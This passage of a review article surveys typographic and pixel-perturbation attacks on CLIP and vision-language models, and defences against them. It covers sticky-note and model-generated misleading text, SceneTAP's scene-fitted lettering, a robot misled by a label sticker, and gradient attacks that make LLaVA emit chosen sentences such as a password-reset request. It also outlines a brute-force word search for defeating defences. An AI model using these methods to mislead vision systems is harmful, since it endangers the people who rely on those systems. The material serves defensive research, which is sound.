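Liu and colleagues compared their chosen heads with 20 random sets of the same size for each model. The random sets were unreliable and lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs by 4 to 12 points on average. But for ViT-bigG/14, the best random set raised accuracy on pictures with text by 12.6 points, about as much as the 12.8 points from the heads selected with the Clarity Score. For that model, careful selection mainly helps by preserving accuracy on unaltered photographs.

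The elaborate feature lists don't seem to make the defence stronger. The July method, which used random directions, did slightly better on RTA-100 with about the same drawbacks. The November paper acknowledges that simpler ways of ranking heads work as well for defence alone. The feature lists show what a head responds to, and researchers can use them to choose heads without any added text.

The same approach brought little or no improvement in large vision-language models, which usually pass all the image tokens to a language model. Text in the image can then still influence the language model, even if it no longer affects a class token.

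### Searching for words that get through

*Dyslexify* cites the rule that a defence must be tested against adaptive attacks, but calls such a test "not feasible" because typographic attacks are not differentiable, so an attacker can't optimise them directly against the defence.

This argument is weak because an attacker who can't change "cat" into "dog" by a small step along a gradient can still try both words. Square Attack, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, uses no gradients either. An attacker could also repeat Qraitem and colleagues' search for misleading text and logos on a model with some of its attention heads turned off.

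Such a search would take little computing time. An attacker who tried 1,000 words in three fonts, four sizes and nine positions on one photograph would produce 108,000 pictures. An undefended ViT-B would label them all in less than two minutes at the speed that Salman and colleagues measured.

Existing tests probably understate what such an attacker could achieve, because each photograph carries only one word, which was not chosen to defeat the defence. After the July intervention, ViT-B/16 still classified 12.6% of the RTA-100 photographs as the written word. If every new word had an independent 12.6% chance of success, ten attempts would fool the model on 74% of photographs. The true figure is probably lower, because some photographs are easier to attack than others, but it would be higher than 12.6%.

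Neither *Dyslexify* nor the two 2026 papers report a search of this kind. Liu and colleagues say that adaptive attacks remain untested, and name strongly warped or very faint lettering as possible ways around their defence. An attacker might also target heads that the defence leaves on. Against the conditional switch, an attacker could look for words that influence the label while keeping each head just below its threshold.

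Qraitem and colleagues found that some logos work as attacks without containing any text, and the heads selected for reading may play little part in those attacks. Faint pixel patterns also remain a problem, because an attacker can still use the network's gradients after heads are switched off, and these defences don't train the network to resist small changes.

### Patch certificates and written words

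The certified defences against patches do not depend on what a patch shows. PatchCleanser's proof requires only that one of its masks covers everything the attacker has changed, so PatchCleanser should protect against a written word as well as a computed pattern, if the word fits under a mask. This is inferred from the proof, not from a test with written words.

Words are usually wider than they are tall, so a square mask has to cover much more of the image than the word does. In a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a word 110 pixels wide and 30 high covers less than 7% of the image, but a square mask has to be at least 110 pixels wide to hide it. PatchCleanser's certified accuracy on ImageNet more than halved when the patch grew from 64 to 112 pixels wide. Wide, flat masks would hide less of the object, but the defender would need more of them to cover writing at other angles.

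PatchCleanser's results also come from classifiers that were trained on ImageNet labels and hardly respond to written words. To certify CLIP, an engineer would have to run the check again with CLIP as the classifier. The certified accuracy could not exceed CLIP's ordinary accuracy and would probably be much lower, because CLIP would have to give the right label under every pair of masks.

PatchCleanser's guarantee does not cover words scattered over the picture. OpenAI's test, for example, placed the same word at eight positions. No single small mask hides all eight, so at least one copy would remain visible wherever the mask was placed. Allowing for two separate patches already makes PatchCleanser's certificate much harder to obtain, and allowing for eight would make it far harder still.

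### The cost of a model that cannot read

The projection removes nearly all of CLIP's ability to read. CLIP matched a picture of a real word with the right word, out of about 20,000, 76% of the time before the projection and 1.4% of the time after it. Dyslexify reduces this ability less. On a test of photographed words with a short list of possible answers, accuracy fell from 55.5% to 25.0% for ViT-B and from 63.5% to 51.3% for ViT-H. Neither of the 2026 papers measures this loss.

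Switching heads off only when they fire strongly protects accuracy on pictures without text, but it still disables them when there is text to read. Defense-Prefix is more flexible because it leaves the image encoder unchanged. A user can include its token when asking about the object and leave it out when asking about the writing, but must know which of the two matters.

The skin-lesion model would work almost as well without the ability to read text. Removing that ability from an X-ray model is a harder choice, since the images often carry an "R" that marks the patient's right side. Searching for shop signs or scanned documents would be nearly impossible without it. A filter for hateful images needs to resist a harmless word written on a hateful picture, but if it can't read, it will miss a hateful caption on a harmless one.

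## 2023 to 2026: attacks on large vision-language models

CLIP can only compare a picture with a list of names. A large vision-language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o or the open model LLaVA, answers questions about a picture in sentences. Users can ask the model to identify the object rather than the writing, but CLIP has no separate way to receive that instruction. One might therefore expect misleading words to do less harm to large vision-language models.

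### From image tokens to an answer

LLaVA-1.5, which Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025), in *Robust-LLaVA*, use as their test model, has three parts. The image encoder is one of OpenAI's CLIP vision transformers. It cuts a picture of 336 by 336 pixels into 576 squares and computes a vector $v_j$ for each. A small network $P$, the projection, converts each vector into the form that the language model uses for words. The language model receives these converted image tokens together with the question $q$ and writes the answer $a$ one piece at a time:

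$$p(a \mid x, q) = \prod_t p\big(a_t \mid P(v_1), \dots, P(v_n),\, q,\, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}\big)$$

Developers first train the projection on captioned images, then train it together with the language model on questions and answers about images. Neither stage changes the encoder's weights, so its weaknesses remain.

The language model has no access to the pixels, so if a faint pattern makes the encoder produce the vectors of a different scene, the language model has almost no information with which to detect the mistake. A sticky note leaves more evidence, because many of the image tokens still describe the object while others carry the word. The whole chain from pixels to answer is also differentiable, so an attacker with the weights can compute how each pixel affects any chosen answer.

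### Sticky notes and larger language models

In 2025, Westerhoff and colleagues showed twelve large vision-language models SCAM's photographs of objects with sticky notes. They asked each model what the picture showed and gave it two possible answers, the object and the word on the note. The table gives model sizes in billions of weights.

| Model | Writing painted over | Handwritten word | Loss in points |
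|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA with Llama 3, 8B | 98.1% | 39.5% | 58.6 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% | 39.1 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13B | 98.9% | 58.0% | 40.9 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% | 14.1 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 97.2% | 58.1% | 39.2 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 99.1% | 52.0% | 47.1 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 97.4% | 81.7% | 15.8 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 90B | 98.9% | 71.0% | 27.9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2% | 88.1% | 11.1 |
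| GPT-4o mini | 99.4% | 84.7% | 14.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% | 8.2 |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% | 2.7 |

Westerhoff and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from the encoder and that a larger language model can compensate for it. The LLaVA rows are their best evidence. All four versions use the same CLIP encoder, which on its own named the object in only 33.9% of the photographs, but LLaVA 34B reached 84.9%. The encoder's output must therefore contain enough information to identify the object, even though CLIP usually favours the written word when it compares the photograph with the two names.

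Larger models don't always do better, though. LLaVA 13B did no better than the 7B version, and Gemma 3 12B did worse than the 4B version. Westerhoff and colleagues themselves note that Llama 3.2 Vision, with 90 billion weights, lost twice as many points as LLaVA 34B. The LLaVA versions also use language models from different developers, so differences in training may explain some of the apparent effect of size. Westerhoff and colleagues can only presume that GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 are much larger.

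Larger language models also made LLaVA better at reading. Its score on OCRBench, a test of text recognition, rose from 532 with a 7B language model to 574 with a 34B one. Better reading and better resistance can therefore go together, whereas some of the evidence on CLIP suggested that models that read well are easier to mislead. Westerhoff and colleagues cite a 2024 study of large vision-language models that found the opposite relationship, so reading ability is not a reliable sign of robustness.

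Digital text is a poorer substitute for handwriting in these tests than it was with CLIP. A digital word fooled the twelve large models in about 62% of the cases where the handwritten one did, compared with about 95% for CLIP-like models. The two kinds of writing had similar average success rates, but they often fooled a model on different photographs.

### A safer encoder and a warning

Using an image encoder that better resisted handwritten notes did not make LLaVA-1.5 7B more resistant to them. Westerhoff and colleagues trained a version of the model with a CLIP-like encoder that had lost only 25 points to the notes when tested alone, compared with 65 for the usual encoder. The new version's accuracy fell 44 points, from 89.7% with the writing painted over to 45.5% with the handwritten word, while the original's fell 42 points, from 97.2% to 54.7%.

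One possible reason is that the test of the encoder alone measures a single embedding for the whole picture, while LLaVA receives hundreds of image tokens. Even if a word doesn't dominate the overall embedding, the tokens that cover the note can still encode it. The experiment used only two encoders and one small language model, without tuning the training settings, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from other combinations.

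Westerhoff and colleagues also added the sentence "Do not get fooled by typographic attacks" to the question, but it made almost no difference. In *Vision-LLMs Can Fool Themselves with Self-Generated Typographic Attacks* (2024), Qraitem, Tasnim and colleagues told models to ignore the text in the image, which worked better, but only for some models. GPT-4V, OpenAI's model of 2023, improved most and LLaVA improved slightly, while InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 got worse. None of the models regained the accuracy it had without an attack.

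### Words chosen by a model

The words on SCAM's notes are unrelated to the objects. Qraitem and colleagues looked for more convincing words, using photographs of pets, cars, flowers, aircraft and food. They prompted LLaVA for the other class most similar to the correct one, or used LLaVA's CLIP encoder to select it. They also prompted GPT-4V for the most confusing text, which produced a wrong class and a sentence to support it. For a Volkswagen, GPT-4V produced "Audi" and a sentence that explained the car's old-fashioned look as an old design re-imagined for a modern era.

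The text went on white strips above and below the photograph, so it covered none of the image. Each model had to choose between the correct class and the wrong classes from the different attacks. The table gives the models' accuracy.

| Model | No text | Random class | Similar class, chosen by CLIP | Similar class, chosen by LLaVA | Class and sentence by GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 72.7% | 66.0% | 38.9% | 50.9% | 31.8% |
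| LLaVA 1.5 | 50.8% | 27.3% | 18.3% | 13.2% | 9.9% |
| InstructBLIP | 60.2% | 26.8% | 20.6% | 22.2% | 14.9% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 27.7% | 25.6% | 25.7% | 25.3% | 22.4% |

Adding the name of a random class to the image lowered GPT-4V's accuracy by 7 points, while adding text that GPT-4V itself had suggested lowered it by 41. A strong model can therefore look robust when tested with arbitrary words and still be easy to mislead with well-chosen ones. Similarly, GPT-4o's loss of under 3 points on SCAM applies only to unrelated words and easily recognised objects. Telling apart 196 models of car is much harder, and a model may rely more on a caption when it is uncertain about the image.

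GPT-4V also seemed sensitive to whether the supporting sentence suited the picture. Adding a sentence written for another image made the attack on it about as effective as using no sentence. The other models were more easily misled by a wrong class with an unsuitable sentence than by the class alone. MiniGPT-4 lost little accuracy in any test, which Qraitem and colleagues attribute to its poor reading, but it was also wrong on most photographs without any text.

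### Words fitted to the scene

In *SceneTAP*, Cao, Xing and colleagues (2024) wanted lettering that looks as if it belongs in the scene, because text on a white strip would look odd in a street. They first tested what makes a word effective. They took 100 pictures with questions that LLaVA-1.5 13B had answered correctly and put different words in the middle of each picture. If the question is what is on someone's wrist, "bracelet" and "tattoo" are possible answers, but "Jessica" is not. Words that answered the question and also suited the picture worked best, and words that did neither worked worst.

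The position of the word also mattered. Cao and colleagues moved a word across two pictures in steps of 10 pixels and measured how far it shifted the model's scores from the right answer to the wrong one. When the question asked about the colour of a towel, the word "gray" was most effective near the towel.

SceneTAP automates these choices with a large vision-language model as planner:

1. The planner receives the picture, the question and the correct answer. It identifies the objects that matter and picks a plausible wrong answer, shortened to a few words.
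2. A second program divides the picture into numbered regions, and the planner picks one where lettering would look natural, such as a sign or a wall.
3. The planner describes how the text should look, and an image generator paints it into that region.

In one example, the question is what a car should do when pedestrians are crossing in front of it. The right answer is "slow down", and the attacker's text is "proceed". Cao and colleagues also printed the generated lettering, placed it in real scenes and photographed them, and the photographs still misled GPT-4o.

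Making the text look natural weakens the attack somewhat, since the most effective position may be one where no sign would hang. The attacker also needs to know in advance what question the model will be asked. This is a serious obstacle with a general chatbot, but less of one with a driving system or a robot, where the model is asked much the same questions repeatedly.

### Replacing the text before answering

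In *QuISE*, Lu, Yin and Huang (2026) tested whether the look or the meaning of such text causes the errors. They used 600 attacked pictures from SCAM, SceneTAP and the 2024 self-generated attacks, and two open models with 7 and 8 billion weights. With the text unchanged, the models answered 57.1% of the questions correctly. Blurring, rotating, shrinking or otherwise restyling the text raised this to only 64.6%, which suggests that the models can read the words in many forms. Changing or removing the text's meaning raised it to 86.6%, close to the 88.9% without an attack. Part of this larger gain is unsurprising, because these changes included deleting the text.

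Their defence, published in August 2026, needs no access to the model's weights. The model lists the text it can see in the picture and selects any that might affect the answer. The defence then makes two copies of the picture and replaces the selected text with a different irrelevant word in each. If $y_0$ is the answer for the original picture and $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the answers for the copies, the final answer is

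$$\hat{y} = \begin{cases} y_1 & \text{if } y_1 \text{ and } y_2 \text{ are valid and equal} \\ y_0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For example, a clock might carry a note reading "taxi", which becomes "velvet" in one copy and "autumn" in another. If the model answers "clock" for both copies, the defence returns "clock". If the user asks what word is on the note, the model's answers for the two copies differ, so the defence returns its answer for the original image. This rule avoids much of the damage to reading ability caused by switching off attention heads in CLIP.

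Across three open models and GPT-4.1 mini, the defence corrected 67.9 to 75.0% of the errors the attacks had caused. It spoiled 0.5 to 1.1% of the answers that had been right under attack. It needs several extra runs of the model for every picture that contains suspicious text. It also relies on the model to find that text, so an attacker who knows about the defence could look for lettering that influences the answer but that the model doesn't list.

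### Deciding when to read

A model that always ignored text would pass SCAM, but it couldn't read a road sign. Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues (2025) argue in *Read or Ignore?* that object-recognition tests reward ignoring text, whereas a driving system has to recognise pedestrians and read signs at the same time. Their benchmark, RIO-Bench, therefore tests both robustness to misleading text and the ability to read. They report that strong models and existing defences fail to balance the two. They also used RIO-Bench to train a defence that learns when to use the text.

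In July 2026, Liu and colleagues applied their defence for CLIP to the encoders of seven large vision-language models. The defence switches off the attention heads that pass on written text. The team tested the models on the RIO-Bench questions that require a model to ignore the text.

| Model | Accuracy without the defence | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 63.0% | 63.9% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 70.1% | 71.7% |
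| Qwen3-VL 30B | 65.0% | 66.1% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 58.2% | 58.5% |
| InternVL3.5 14B | 53.1% | 53.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 44.4% | 46.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48.2% | 49.8% |

The average gain is under two points for every model, compared with 12 to 23 points for CLIP on the RTA-100 photographs, although the paper's summary calls the gains substantial. Many of these models have no class token, so Liu and colleagues searched for the heads using the first image token instead. They also had to disable each chosen head completely instead of cutting only its link to the class token. Accuracy on unaltered pictures changed by less than one point.

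Within the Qwen and InternVL families, the largest model was not the most accurate under attack. Accuracy under attack depends on the difficulty of the questions as well as the effect of the text, so it doesn't show how much accuracy each model lost to the attack. The 30B Qwen model also uses only about 3 billion of its weights at a time, which makes its size misleading.

The models in these two 2026 studies date from 2025 or earlier, so the results, like SCAM's, are weak evidence of how the models released in 2026 would perform.

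### A robot that picks up the label

A wrong answer does more damage when a machine acts on it. In May 2026, *Not What You Asked For* reported a simulated test of a household robot that has to find an object, pick it up and carry it to a given place. The robot's original detector doesn't respond to written words, so the researchers added CLIP to make the final choice of target. The test is therefore of CLIP inside a robot, not of a large vision-language model.

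CLIP compared each detected object with the name of the target. Other objects had similarities of 0.17 to 0.25 and the real target 0.28 to 0.30, so the researchers set the threshold for a match at 0.28. They then placed a sticker with the target's name on a surface along the robot's route, closer to its starting point than the target. The sticker could score as high as the real target, so no threshold would have separated them.

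Without an attack, the robot completed only 10 of 1,199 trials. In another 49, it failed only at the last step, putting the object down. The researchers attacked only these 59 trials, because a failure in any other might have had nothing to do with the sticker. Under attack, the robot picked up the wrong object in 40 of the 59 (67.8%). It did so in 7 of the 10 trials it had completed and 33 of the other 49.

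In 37 of the 40 cases the robot took the sticker itself. In the other three it took a knife standing in front of a partly hidden sticker. The robot also stored CLIP's label in a map of the room. In several trials it saw the sticker, explored elsewhere for some seconds and then came back for it, so hiding the sticker after the robot first saw it would not have helped.

The test favoured the attacker in that the robot always encountered the sticker before the target. The researchers also ran it in simulation, on a system they had assembled for the test, although they had first misled EmbCLIP, an existing navigation agent that uses CLIP. The paper cites CHAI, which attacks robots controlled by large vision-language models by optimising the words on a sign together with their colour, font and position. CHAI succeeded in more than 87% of experiments with real robotic vehicles.

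### Faint pixel changes

Malik and colleagues attacked LLaVA-1.5 with projected gradient methods and full access to the weights. They compared the usual CLIP encoder with FARE, its adversarially trained version. They also tested two larger encoders, ViT-H and ViT-G, which other researchers had adversarially trained from scratch on web images. They retrained LLaVA's projection and language model for each of these two.

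The caption score in the table measures agreement with human-written captions and can exceed 100. The reading test consists of questions about text in photographs.

| Encoder | Captions, no attack | Captions, 4/255 | Captions, 8/255 | Reading, no attack | Reading, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 126.5 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 44.1% | 0% |
| FARE | 117.3 | 35.1 | 18.0 | 33.4% | 9.7% |
| Robust ViT-H | 108.4 | 73.6 | 43.9 | 25.1% | 15.9% |
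| Robust ViT-G | 110.4 | 76.6 | 47.1 | 24.3% | 14.5% |

With the ordinary CLIP encoder, the attack destroyed nearly all useful output even at small budgets. Malik and colleagues also tried to make LLaVA produce three chosen sentences, one of them a request to reset a password, for each of 25 photographs. All 75 attempts succeeded at every budget with CLIP, and none did with the robust ViT-G. With FARE, no attempt succeeded at 4/255, but 12% did at 8/255.

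A better encoder clearly helped here, unlike in Westerhoff and colleagues' test with sticky notes. The difference makes sense if pixel attacks work by corrupting the encoder's output, because an encoder that resists them stops the error before it reaches the language model. A written word really is in the picture, so the encoder's output is correct, and the error arises when the language model gives the word too much weight.

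Robust encoders protect LLaVA against faint patterns but make it much worse at reading. Its score on the reading test fell from 44.1% to about 25%. Malik and colleagues tried to avoid this loss by giving LLaVA both CLIP and the robust ViT-G. Captions for ordinary images were nearly as good as with CLIP alone. Under a somewhat weaker attack at 4/255, however, the caption score was 18.1, compared with 93.2 for the robust encoder alone, because the attacker only needs to corrupt the tokens from the weaker encoder.

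Warnings in the prompt helped as little against pixel perturbations as against typographic attacks. When the prompt mentioned that the image might contain adversarial changes, the caption score with CLIP rose from 3.0 to 5.0 at 4/255. A random sentence raised it to 5.3, so the small gain probably did not come from the warning's content.

Most of the evidence on patches comes from models that turn a picture and an instruction directly into a robot's movements. *Not What You Asked For* cites work in which adversarial patches reduced such a model's task success to zero. It also cites work in which computed textures on objects caused failure rates of up to 96.7%.

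### Scale against words and against pixels

The largest language models in the LLaVA and Gemma families resisted attacks that used unrelated words far better than the small models did, with no special training against attacks. The benefit of size is irregular, and GPT-4V's results show that a more plausible word may still mislead a capable model.

Malik and colleagues' study provides no comparable evidence for pixel attacks, because they varied only the encoder and used the same 7B language model throughout. Moving from FARE, with 304 million weights, to the robust ViT-H, with 632 million, doubled the caption score at 4/255, but the larger encoder had also received far more adversarial training. Moving from ViT-H to ViT-G, which has a billion weights and had similar training, added only three points. Training therefore seems to matter more than size, which fits Bartoldson and colleagues'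 finding that scale alone is an impractical way to make image classifiers robust.

A larger language model may also help less against pixel attacks than against typographic ones. It can compare a written word with an object when the image tokens describe both, but after a successful pixel attack the tokens may no longer describe the object. Attackers with the weights can compute the gradient through a large language model just as they can through a small one.
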